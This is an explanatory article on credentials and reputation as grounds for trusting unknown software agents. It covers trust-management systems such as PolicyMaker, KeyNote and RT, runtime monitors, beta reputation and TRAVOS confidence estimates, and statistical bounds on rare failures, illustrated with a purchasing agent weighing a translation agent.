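# Credentials and Reputation as Grounds for Trusting an Agent

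## What are credentials and reputation, as grounds for trusting an agent?

Credentials and reputation are the two main kinds of evidence a software agent can use to decide whether to deal with an agent it does not know. An agent here is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, with some freedom in how it does tasks such as buying, negotiating, searching, or passing work on to other programs. A credential is a digitally signed statement by a third party about the unknown agent, comparable to a diploma or a trading licence. Reputation is an estimate of the unknown agent's reliability, computed from its past behaviour. The use of credentials was developed by security engineers, and that of reputation by researchers on online markets and on multi-agent systems, in which agents with different owners interact. From the mid-1990s on, the two groups worked largely separately.

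An organisation that runs all the agents itself has little need of credentials or reputation, because it knows each agent directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisational boundaries, adds a middle case, in which several organisations have accepted shared rules and can rely on that binding agreement. In an open environment, an agent has neither direct knowledge of the other agents nor a binding agreement to rely on. This has become a practical problem with agents that run on language models. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) considers it a fundamental limitation of current language-model agents that they cannot tell, at the start of a dialogue, how far to trust each other.

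### A purchasing agent and a translation agent

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a supply contract translated by Friday. It searches a directory and finds a translation agent run by a firm the manufacturer has never heard of. The translation agent would have to read the whole contract, including prices that the manufacturer wants to keep from its competitors. The purchasing agent therefore faces two risks, a bad translation and a leak. The purchasing agent is the relying agent, the one that must decide whether to trust the other, and the translation agent is the counterpart.

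The translation agent might offer two credentials. In one, a translators' association states that the agent passed its test in legal translation. In the other, an auditing firm states that the operator deletes customers' documents after delivery. The association and the auditing firm are the issuers. To sign a statement digitally, the issuer computes a code from it with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits both the statement and the key. The check fails if somebody alters the statement afterwards or signs it with a different key.

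The purchasing agent evaluates these statements using its policy, the rules stating which credentials or other facts are enough to allow which request. The manufacturer's policy might allow confidential documents to go only to an agent that holds a deletion audit less than a year old from one of three named auditors. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of AI agents, describes similar policies, under which a client may accept credentials only from authorities on its own list or require at least two independent audits. When the purchasing agent can derive from its policy and the credentials it has that the request is allowed, that derivation is a proof of compliance.

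The literature uses "credential" more loosely than this. Artz and Gil (2007), in *A Survey of Trust in Computer Science and the Semantic Web*, found no precise common definition of the word, and they point out that a user name with the right password serves the same purpose when someone logs in to a computer. Strangers share no password, so the signed statement is the form that matters between them.

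Reputation instead draws on the agent's past work. Suppose 340 earlier customers have used the translation agent, and each has left a rating that reports whether one job was on time and accurate. A reputation system combines these ratings into a score. If the manufacturer has used the agent before, its own experience counts too. *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey of the field by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), separates such direct evidence from what others report, because the relying agent has to judge whether it can believe the reporter.

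Reputation also differs from trust, although people often use the words interchangeably. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, points out that one can trust somebody because of a good reputation or despite a bad one, for instance after years of good dealings in private. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for the task, so an agent with a high reputation score may still not get a high-stakes job.

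### Who it is, what it may do, what it will do

"Can the purchasing agent trust the translation agent?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A credential can establish who an agent is, including which firm operates it, which key it signs with, and whether it is the same agent that answered yesterday. Most certificate systems of the 1990s established only identity. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) examined the two best known, PGP, which individuals used for secure email, and X.509, a framework in which official authorities certify keys. Both tied a key to a name. An application that received a signed request had to check the signatures, make sure that nobody had revoked the certificates, find a path from a certifier it trusted to the key, and extract the name. It then had to look up the name in its own list to see what that person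 was allowed to do. The certificates didn't help with this lookup, and a failure there could be just as dangerous as a failure in the link between key and name.

An application must check what its counterpart is allowed to do, so Blaze and colleagues proposed attaching permissions to the key itself. In their example, a key may sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, and of up to $5,000 when another authorised key countersigns. The order's validity does not depend on the name or rank of the person behind the key. Sometimes the name should stay hidden, as in an electronic vote, where the system must verify that someone is a registered voter but perhaps must not be able to identify them.

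People grant permission, so the manufacturer decides whether the translation agent may read the contract. If its policy allows this, the agent has permission, whatever happens afterwards. Trusting a counterpart involves predicting what it will do, and the prediction can be wrong. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or return a good turn, even though it has an opportunity to gain by defecting. The translation agent has such an opportunity as soon as it receives the prices. Artz and Gil argue that trust is worth modelling only where deception is possible, that is, where the outcome may differ from what the parties expected or agreed.

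People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Blaze and colleagues warn that a PGP user who signs another's key is expressing a belief that the key belongs to that person, not an opinion of the person's integrity. Thirty years later, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of AI agents registered on a blockchain, gives the same warning about newer tools. It says that decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that their holders control, establish identity but not behavioural reputation, and that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain but not its owner's conduct. The deletion audit in the example is a harder case because it does concern conduct, but only what the auditor saw at the time. The purchasing agent still has to judge whether that conduct will continue next week.

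Reputation can also mislead, because trusting an agent with one task doesn't mean trusting it with another. Marsh, whose work is discussed next, would let his brother drive him to the airport but not fly the plane. Good ratings for writing hotel brochures are little evidence that an agent can handle supply contracts, and no evidence that it keeps secrets if no customer could have noticed a leak.

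### Where the two traditions began

Researchers tried to compute trust slightly before they tried to manage it through credentials. In his University of Stirling doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) represented one agent's trust in another as a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excluded +1, which would mean blind trust, because someone who trusts blindly no longer considers the other party at all, and Marsh did not count that as trust. Zero covers several cases, including a stranger about whom the agent has no evidence yet.

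His central formula gives agent *x*'s trust in agent *y* for a particular situation α:

T(y, α) = U(α) × I(α) × T̂(y)

U is the utility that *x* expects from the situation, between −1 and +1. I is the situation's importance to *x*, between 0 and 1. T̂(y) is *x*'s general estimate of *y*, drawn from earlier situations of a similar kind; a realistic agent takes the average of its past values, an optimist the highest and a pessimist the lowest. The agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

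threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + T̂(y)) × I(α)

As an invented example, suppose the purchasing agent has used the translation agent a few times, with an average trust of 0.5, and rates utility at 0.8, importance at 0.9 and competence at 0.8. Situational trust is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. For a brochure with a perceived risk of 0.2, the threshold is about 0.14, so the purchasing agent goes ahead. For the confidential contract, with a risk of 0.6, the threshold rises to about 0.42 and the purchasing agent declines, although its opinion of the translation agent is the same.

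The formulas are rough, as Marsh says. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so distrust of an agent in a situation with negative utility can come out as trust. Importance appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out unless it is zero. The lasting idea is to separate a graded estimate from the decision to act, which depends on whether the estimate passes a threshold. Jøsang later called the two "reliability trust" and "decision trust", and illustrated them with a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill may well use it in a real fire, without believing the rope is any safer.

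The credential tradition got its name, "trust management", in 1996. On 6 January, Blaze (1996) posted *"Trust management" vs. "certified identity"* to the cypherpunks mailing list, describing work with Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy on PolicyMaker, a system in which whoever certifies a key states what the key is trusted to do instead of whom it belongs to. Their paper of the same year presented trust management as a problem in its own right, made up of policies, credentials and the relationships by which one party relies on another to issue credentials. In their opening example, a bank requires at least *k* officers to approve a loan of up to a million dollars. This requirement is a policy, and an employee's proof that she counts as one of the *k* is a credential. The bank must also specify who may issue such credentials. PolicyMaker took the policy, the credentials and a description of the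 proposed action, and returned a yes or a no, or in some cases the further restrictions under which the action would be acceptable.

Also in 1996, Lars Rasmusson and Sverker Jansson introduced the contrast between hard and soft security in a paper built around a simulated market. According to Jøsang, they used "hard security" for traditional mechanisms such as authentication and access control, with passwords as the everyday example, and "soft security" for social control, in which members of a community watch one another and sanction those who misbehave. Jøsang adds that the two guard against different dangers. Hard security protects an owner's information from people who should not have it, under an explicit written policy. The danger in soft security's case is poor or deceitful services, and people are protected from them by norms that a community develops over time and may never write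 down. The purchasing agent needs both in a single transaction, since it must guard a contract and rely on a translation.

Later writers extended the adjectives "hard" and "soft" from security to trust, calling trust hard when it rests on credentials and a proof of compliance, and soft when it rests on reputation. The term "trust management" has been used in two senses. Blaze and colleagues used it to mean credentials and policies, whereas Jøsang (2010), in *Trust Management in Online Communities*, gives "soft security" as another name for it, so readers have to check which tradition a writer belongs to.

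Most surveys now repeat the distinction between credentials and reputation in the form Artz and Gil gave it. They sort research on trust in computer science into four areas: policy-based trust, reputation-based trust, general models of trust, and trust in information sources. The first two describe ways of establishing trust. Policy-based trust relies on "hard evidence" such as credentials, while reputation-based trust estimates future behaviour from past interactions. Artz and Gil took this pair from Bonatti and colleagues, who had argued in 2005 for integrating the two. They also noted that both methods transfer trust from one party to another and so face the same regress, since an agent must trust whoever issued the credential or gave the rating. Policy-based systems usually end the regress by naming an authority, but reputation-based systems often have no authority to name.

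### The two compared

| | Credentials (hard trust) | Reputation (soft trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | Signed statements by issuers that the relying agent accepts | The relying agent's own dealings with the counterpart, and other parties' ratings |
| Form of the answer | Usually yes or no to a particular request | A degree, which a threshold turns into a decision |
| Time to which the evidence refers | The moment when the issuer examined the counterpart or granted it a right | The whole period of recorded interactions, up to the latest rating |
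| Needed before it can start | An issuer that the relying agent accepts, the issuer's public key, and a policy | Past interactions, someone to record them, and an identity that stays the same from one to the next |

"Hard" and "soft" describe the kind of evidence, not its strength. An association that certifies anyone who pays its fee produces signatures as sound as those of an association with a demanding test. Ten thousand jobs with few complaints, reported by customers who had no reason to lie, may be far better evidence of good translation than either certificate. Hard and soft evidence also don't divide strictly by the form of answer they give. PGP let users grade the people who vouched for keys, so a cautious user could require two fully trusted signatures where another accepted two marginally trusted ones.

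The last row of the table matters most to a newcomer. A new translation agent can show its deletion audit to its first customer, but it will have no ratings until somebody risks hiring it. A lasting identity is needed to guard against an abuse that Ramchurn and colleagues describe, in which an agent sells poor goods, leaves once it is paid, and rejoins the system under another name.

Credentials are also limited by the supply of issuers. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, cryptographic standards for signed claims about AI agents already existed in August 2026, but there was no widely trusted public infrastructure for issuing and verifying those claims. It compares the missing infrastructure to Let's Encrypt, the free service that made certificates common for websites. Without an equivalent for agents, the purchasing agent may well receive a valid signature from an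 auditor it knows as little about as the translation agent.

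## What does a valid credential establish about an agent?

A valid credential establishes that whoever held the issuer's private key signed a particular statement. A proof of compliance also shows that this statement, together with any others presented, satisfies the relying agent's policy. Neither establishes that the agent will behave well. That conclusion needs further premises about the issuers, the agent and the time since the signing, and a valid signature is not evidence for those premises.

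### One authorisation, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer finds its list of three named auditors too short and adopts a more general rule. A translation agent may now read confidential contracts if an accredited auditor certifies that the agent's operator deletes customers' documents and a company the manufacturer knows vouches for the agent. Here, that company is a logistics firm that runs its own agents and has used the translation agent.

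*Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) presents RT, a family of languages for writing such rules precisely. In RT, a role is a set of members, written after the name of the party that controls it. For instance, Board.accredited is the set of auditors that the accreditation board has accredited, and only the board can define its members. An arrow means "includes". In one of the paper's examples, a web publisher gives a discount to preferred customers who hold a student ID from an accredited university. The manufacturer's rule has much the same structure, with auditors in place of universities. Below, M is the manufacturer and T is the translation agent's key.

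| | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | M.reader ← M.certified ∩ M.vouched | An agent may read the contract if it belongs to both of the manufacturer's groups, "certified" and "vouched". |
| P2 | M.certified ← M.auditor.deletes | "Certified" includes every agent whose operator deletes documents, according to an auditor the manufacturer accepts. |
| P3 | M.auditor ← Board.accredited | The manufacturer accepts every auditor that the board accredits. |
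| P4 | M.vouched ← Logistics.reliable | "Vouched" includes every agent that the logistics firm calls reliable. |
| C1 | Board.accredited ← Auditor | The board accredits the auditor. |
| C2 | Auditor.deletes ← T | The auditor certifies that the operator of T deletes documents. |
| C3 | Logistics.reliable ← T | The logistics firm vouches for T. |

P1 to P4 are the manufacturer's policy and need no signature, because the manufacturer wrote them itself. C1 to C3 are credentials, signed by the board, the auditor and the logistics firm. The purchasing agent checks the three signatures and the dates, and then derives the answer:

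1. By C1 and P3, the auditor is one that the manufacturer accepts.
2. By step 1, C2 and P2, T is certified.
3. By C3 and P4, T is vouched for.
4. By steps 2 and 3 and P1, T may read the contract.

This proves that a request signed with the key T complies with the manufacturer's policy, given that the holders of three particular private keys signed C1 to C3. The conclusion follows logically from the credentials, and cryptography prevents anyone else from forging the signatures, provided that the software has no bugs and nobody has broken the signature scheme.

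*Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, 1998) defines such a proof more generally. Each policy or credential is a pair (*f*, *s*), where *s* is its source and *f* is a program that reads a shared list of approvals and may add records to it. A record (*i*, *s*, *R*) means that statement number *i*, from source *s*, approves action *R*. The checker starts the list with a record containing only the request, runs the programs, several times each if necessary, and approves the request if the record (0, POLICY, *R*) appears. In the example, the credentials would add their approvals, and the policy would add the final record once it found the approvals it needs.

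Because *f* can be any program, no algorithm can decide every case, and the problem remains hard even under several natural restrictions. Blaze and colleagues therefore identified a narrower class of statements that a computer can check quickly. Li and colleagues instead restricted the language, so that every RT credential translates into a rule in negation-free Datalog, a simple logic language.

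The checker manipulates the words in these statements without interpreting them. In PolicyMaker, the names of sources are just strings. *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) adds that the system never tries to interpret the strings that stand for actions. If every party wrote "purple" in place of "deletes", the derivation would work the same way. The meaning of "deletes" depends on an understanding between the auditor and the manufacturer. RT relies on shared vocabulary documents for this, which should explain in ordinary language when an issuer ought to grant each attribute.

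### From a valid proof to good conduct

The manufacturer wants its prices to stay secret. The proof gives it reason to expect this only if five further premises hold. In each invented case below, one premise fails and the prices leak, even though every signature is still valid.

1. *The right party still holds the key.* A former employee of the operator copied the translation agent's private key before leaving and now runs a program that signs requests with it. The purchasing agent cannot tell these requests from the real agent's.
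2. *The issuer is honest and competent.* The auditor inspects the operator's document store but doesn't think to ask about the nightly backups, from which a thief later takes the contract. A dishonest auditor might have signed without inspecting anything.
3. *The attribute was true when the issuer certified it.* An operator can deceive even a careful auditor, for instance with a test server that deletes everything while the server for real customers keeps copies.
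4. *The attribute is still true.* The auditor visits in February. In March the operator moves to a cheaper storage company that keeps deleted files for ninety days, and the certificate runs until the following February.
5. *The attribute predicts the conduct in question.* The operator deletes every document after delivery, exactly as the auditor certified, but the agent has already sent the prices to a competitor.

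The first two premises must hold for every signer in the derivation. A thief with the board's key could accredit a fictitious auditor and then certify any agent in its name. The accreditation in C1 is some evidence that the auditor is competent, but relying on it requires evidence that the board is competent too.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up. If the manufacturer gives each of the five premises a probability of 95 per cent, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. This is the probability that the certificate gives the manufacturer a sound reason to expect good behaviour. The probability that the agent will behave well is a separate figure, since an agent with a worthless certificate may still be honest. Researchers have tested the fifth premise by comparing certified websites with others.

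A "yes" from a credential check doesn't show how many parties the answer depends on. *QuanTM* (West, Aviv and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a bicycle maker's order database, which an online shop may query only if one of two trusted stores approves the request. One of these stores has delegated its rights to another company's shop, so under the rules of KeyNote, the successor to PolicyMaker, that shop can also approve requests. KeyNote returns the same value whether a trusted store or this shop approves the request, although the shop's approval depends on an additional party. West and colleagues argue that an agent relying on credentials should consider how trustworthy the delegating parties are, and not trust the credentials outright.

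*The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) acknowledges this dependence by listing conditions for KeyNote's answers to be useful. The application must describe each request accurately, its policy must rely only on parties that deserve trust, and the application itself must be trustworthy. The condition about parties deserving trust covers much of the second premise above, so KeyNote assumes something that the manufacturer still has to find out.

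### Why new credentials cannot carry bad news

Suppose another accredited auditor finds the copies on the operator's server and signs a statement about them. In KeyNote, this statement cannot reduce the agent's access because KeyNote is monotonic, meaning that adding a credential never lowers the result of a request and removing one never raises it.

In KeyNote, adding a credential can never lower the result of a request. An application lists the possible results from lowest to highest, for example "reject", "approve and log" and "approve". Each credential or policy statement gets the lower of two values, one for whether the request meets its conditions and one for the support of the parties it names. When several statements by the same party apply, KeyNote takes the highest value, so a new credential can only raise that value or leave it unchanged. If a statement requires several parties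 to agree, KeyNote uses the lowest of their values, which cannot fall when one of them gains support. Conditions can contain the word "not", but only about the request itself, such as its amount, and never about the absence of another credential.

Because KeyNote is monotonic, it may refuse a legitimate request when a credential fails to arrive, but it will not approve one that it would otherwise have refused. Li and colleagues chose monotonic rules for RT because a rule such as "approve unless somebody has complained" normally requires complete information about complaints, which is very hard to get when many independent parties hold it. An agent that chooses which credentials to present would also have a strong incentive to leave out any complaint.

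Bad news about an agent can therefore lower the result only if a good credential stops counting. An issuer can include an expiry date as a condition of the credential. It can also revoke the credential early, but KeyNote has no revocation service, so the application must find out about the revocation and leave the credential out. Alternatively, the policy can require a recent signed statement that the credential is still valid, for example one no more than a day old. The result then falls when the auditor stops issuing these statements, but honest agents are also refused whenever the auditor's server is down. All of these methods leave some delay between the change in the agent and the refusal.

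Other designs allow negative statements. *Trust Management* (Ardagna, Damiani and colleagues, 2007) describes REFEREE, a system for web applications in which policies and credentials can deny an action as well as permit it. It returns true, false or unknown, so it can distinguish a reason to refuse from a lack of information. REFEREE also lets a policy control the fetching of credentials, which matters because someone other than the applicant has to look for complaints.

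Monotonicity also means that other parties can widen access without any action by the manufacturer. Under P3, the board can accredit new auditors, and each of them can certify any number of agents. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, argue that such delegation makes it more important to analyse a policy's safety separately. A proof of compliance covers one request and the credentials available now, whereas a safety analysis might test whether a competitor's agent could ever gain access if the board and the auditors signed further statements. In an older general model of access rights, no algorithm can answer such questions in every case. For trust management, Li and colleagues found that an algorithm can decide most of the safety questions they studied in polynomial time, which means that the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the policy.

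### Reporting an attribute and granting authority

C2 certifies an attribute, and the manufacturer decides what follows from it. Other credentials grant authority, like the permission to sign purchase orders that Blaze and colleagues attached to a key. KeyNote was built for such grants, and Li and colleagues use the example of a bookshop to show that it cannot express the rule that any student gets a discount. The bookshop could authorise the university to give the discount, but then the university would have to sign a separate grant for each student at each shop. Or the university could create a key to represent students, along with one for every other group that a shop might care about. With an attribute credential, a single student ID works in every shop, and each shop sets its own discount.

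An attribute credential can be false, so the relying agent has to ask whether the issuer knew the facts and whether they have changed. A grant of authority over money or a document isn't true or false, although it may be unwise, so the relying agent needs to know whether the issuer had the authority to give and how far that authority extends.

In one of the KeyNote examples, a company's policy lets the finance director's key authorise spending below $10,000. The director lets a vice president and any one of five middle managers jointly approve sums below $7,500, and the system logs every approval from $2,500 upwards. A request for $5,500 from the vice president and a manager is approved and logged. The same request from two managers fails. The director also cannot pass on more authority than the policy gives her. If she signed a credential for $50,000, a request for that amount would still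 fail, because it exceeds the policy's limit and KeyNote uses the lower of the results from the policy and the credential.

A limit of this kind caps the damage whether the key holder is a thief or an honest agent that makes a mistake. The manufacturer doesn't need to predict anything about the agent to know that a single order cannot exceed $7,500.

Whoever relies on the credential needs to check that the limit covers the harm they have in mind. A limit on each order that allows one order of $7,000 would also allow twenty, which would cost $140,000 together, unless the application also gives KeyNote a running total to test. KeyNote only gives advice, so another program has to block the order, and KeyNote cannot stop that program from ignoring the advice.

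### What enforcement can guarantee

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a blocking program of this kind can guarantee. He considered monitors that watch another program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, a class that includes firewalls and most operating system access controls. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a policy only if three conditions hold, where P̂(σ) means that the policy accepts the run, or sequence of steps, σ.

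- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run τ has broken the policy, no continuation can repair it: if P̂(τ) is false, P̂(τσ) is false for every σ.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps: if P̂(σ) is false, it is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some *i*.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation, which the monitor can stop when it occurs.

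In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and switches to the second when the program first reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send. If the translation agent ran on the manufacturer's own computers, such a monitor could stop the contract from leaving by any method the monitor recognises as sending. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

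This scheme fits the manufacturer's real wishes less well, because it wants the agent to send back the translation but reveal nothing about the prices to anyone else. Whether a message reveals the prices depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the prices had been different, and no single run contains that information. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also prevents leaks, such as a ban on all messages to outsiders. Stricter rules also block legitimate work. For example, a monitor that immediately halts every program prevents all leaks but also stops the agent from translating anything.

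In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting altogether. The seller might always deliver later, so there is no finite point at which it has definitely failed to deliver.

Adding a deadline removes that difficulty. "Translated by Friday" is a safety property, since the violation is complete when Friday ends. But a monitor prevents violations by halting the program, and the deadline still passes if the monitor halts the translation agent. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor could enforce that rule if the limit were measured in the program's own steps instead. Later researchers proved that monitors that can also suppress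 a program's actions, or insert actions of their own, can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

Quality is difficult to ensure because, even if a program could reliably recognise a bad translation and a monitor held it back, the manufacturer would be left without a translation.

All these guarantees also assume that the monitor controls the program it watches. The translation agent, T, runs on its operator's computers, and the manufacturer controls only its own document server, which can refuse the contract to any agent without a valid proof of compliance. Once the server releases the contract, the manufacturer cannot stop T from copying the prices or passing them on. It can put less at risk, for instance by replacing the prices with placeholders before sending the document. But it must still rely on T to translate the rest correctly, because an agent with permission to read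 a clause can mistranslate it.

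## What does a record of past behaviour allow one to predict?

A record of past behaviour lets one estimate how often an agent will do similar work well, provided that the record is accurate and the agent does not change. These estimates are most reliable for failures that are frequent and easy to see, such as late deliveries. They are much less reliable for rare disasters, and a clean record may provide no evidence against harm that nobody notices.

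### From ratings to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used a standard method from statistics to turn a list of good and bad outcomes into a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the translation agent does any one job well. The purchasing agent doesn't know *p*, so at first it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then learns of *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones. For a given *p*, the probability of that sequence is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each value of *p* is now proportional to this expression, which gives a curve called a beta distribution. The probability that the next job goes well is the average of *p* under the curve:

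∫ p × pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result follows because the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ equals a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b, and nearly all the factors cancel.

In effect, the purchasing agent adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to the real ones. An agent with no record gets 0.5. An agent with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones gets 19/22, or about 0.86, slightly below its actual success rate of 0.9. Jøsang and Ismail's example has seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives 0.8. This is the average value of *p*, though they call it the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, where the curve peaks.

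A newcomer starts at 0.5 because the purchasing agent has no record of its work, not because half of all newcomers do bad work. If the purchasing agent knew that most new agents in the directory were good, it could start the count with more imaginary good jobs. A drawback of starting at 0.5 is that an agent with two good jobs and six bad ones, whose estimate is 0.3, would gain by returning under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes an older system, Sporas, that avoids this by giving newcomers the lowest possible reputation.

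In the beta system, a customer who is half satisfied can report 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. The system can also give more weight to valuable transactions, so that an agent can't build an excellent reputation on trivial ones.

### Why the amount of evidence matters

An agent with five good jobs and no bad ones gets 6/7, which also rounds to 0.86. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, wanted their trust model, TRAVOS, to distinguish such a short record from a long one. They added a second number, which they call confidence: the probability that the true *p* lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.05, the figures are:

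| Record | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | 10% |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.86 | 28% |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.86 | 51% |
| 189 good, 29 bad | 0.86 | 97% |

For one job, the last three agents are equally good choices, because the estimate already averages over the possible values of *p*. The length of the record matters if the manufacturer wants a supplier for a whole year. Suppose it would regret hiring an agent whose true *p* is below 0.75. The probability of hiring such an agent is about 18 per cent with the five-job record, 7 per cent with the twenty-job record and practically zero with the longest one.

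Estimates from short records also change more easily. One more bad job would lower the first agent's estimate from 0.86 to 0.75, but it would lower the second agent's only to 0.83. A relying agent with low confidence therefore has good reason to look for more evidence before it decides.

### What the formula assumes about the translation agent

Suppose 331 of the translation agent's 340 ratings are good. The formula gives an estimate of 332/342, or about 0.97, and the record is long enough for high confidence in it. Applying this figure to the manufacturer's contract requires several assumptions that we cannot check with the formula.

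Customer ratings help predict the quality of an agent's future work only if customers judged the past work correctly. Many people hire a translator because they can't read the other language, so they can tell whether a translated contract arrived on time but not whether it means the same as the original. An error may come to light only in a lawsuit years after the customer left a good rating.

The ratings also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so the nine bad ones might all concern late brochures or all concern serious mistranslations. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem in a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They found that records which don't distinguish the two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic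 conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Other people's reports about the translation agent predict how it will serve a new customer only if the reports are honest and the agent treats its customers alike. Teacy and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold in general. A business partner may exaggerate the agent's successes, a competitor may exaggerate its failures, and anyone who can forge ratings can do both. Even if every report is true, the agent may put more effort into jobs for large customers, so their ratings would mislead a small customer.

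A record of past jobs helps predict future ones only if they are similar. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) argues that an agent may behave differently when it provides a different service, so a relying agent should assess each kind of obligation separately. If 338 of the 340 jobs were public brochures and the other two were confidential contracts, both done well, the estimate for contracts is 0.75, with very low confidence. Combining all the ratings gives 0.97, but almost all of that evidence concerns brochures.

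The brochure record shows that the agent delivers on time and writes readable text, but not whether it keeps secrets, since its customers were going to publish the brochures anyway. A good record can also mislead when the stakes are higher, even if the service is the same. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales.

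Evidence from a related task can still be useful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, and calculated the lowest confidence in the car's safety consistent with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 in summer. Further winter driving added less and less, because it couldn't show whether summer was as safe. The manufacturer would be moving from brochures to contracts, which are harder and offer more temptation, so it has no similar reason to think that the new task is as safe as the old one.

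The agent's disposition must also be stable. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes this and that the assumption is often unsafe. The translation agent's operator could replace its program and keep all 340 ratings. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of old ratings with a forgetting factor, but the estimate still changes only after new ratings arrive.

Finally, the formula treats the outcomes as independent once *p* is fixed. If 200 of the jobs were versions of the same hotel brochure, they would provide much less evidence than 200 different texts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, an ever longer run of successes can eventually lower their confidence in a reliability claim, unless they think the software might be free of faults. This can happen because an unbroken run is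 also what one would expect if the tests merely repeated each other.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose all 340 jobs were confidential contracts and none leaked. The beta estimate is 341/342, or 99.7 per cent, but the manufacturer also needs to know how high the leak rate could be, given this record.

If the true leak rate is *q*, the probability of *n* jobs without a leak is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest *q* that the record does not make implausible, at the usual 5 per cent level, satisfies

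(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, so q ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, which is close when *q* is small. After 340 clean jobs, the upper bound is 3/340, or roughly 1 leak in 113 jobs. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 clean jobs. A single leak would raise the requirement to about 4,700 jobs.

This "rule of three" is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The 95 per cent means that if the leak rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. A Bayesian would instead start with an assumption about *q* and calculate a limit that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses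 that these two kinds of confidence mean radically different things, although they give almost the same number here if all values of *q* are equally likely at the start.

The number of past jobs needed to justify trusting an agent depends on what is at stake. Suppose a leak would cost the manufacturer $1 million, and using the translation agent saves $500 per contract. Leaving aside the quality of the translation, using the agent is worthwhile only if it leaks fewer than 1 in 2,000 contracts. Showing this from the record alone would take 6,000 contracts without a leak, or 115 years at one a week. A late brochure costs little, so a few dozen ratings may be enough to choose a translator for brochures.

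One response is to predict fewer jobs ahead, because a clean record supports a short extension far better than a long one. If all values of *p* are equally likely at the start, the probability that the next *m* jobs are all clean after *n* clean ones is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 340 clean contracts, that probability is 97 per cent for the next ten, but only 50 per cent for the next 340.

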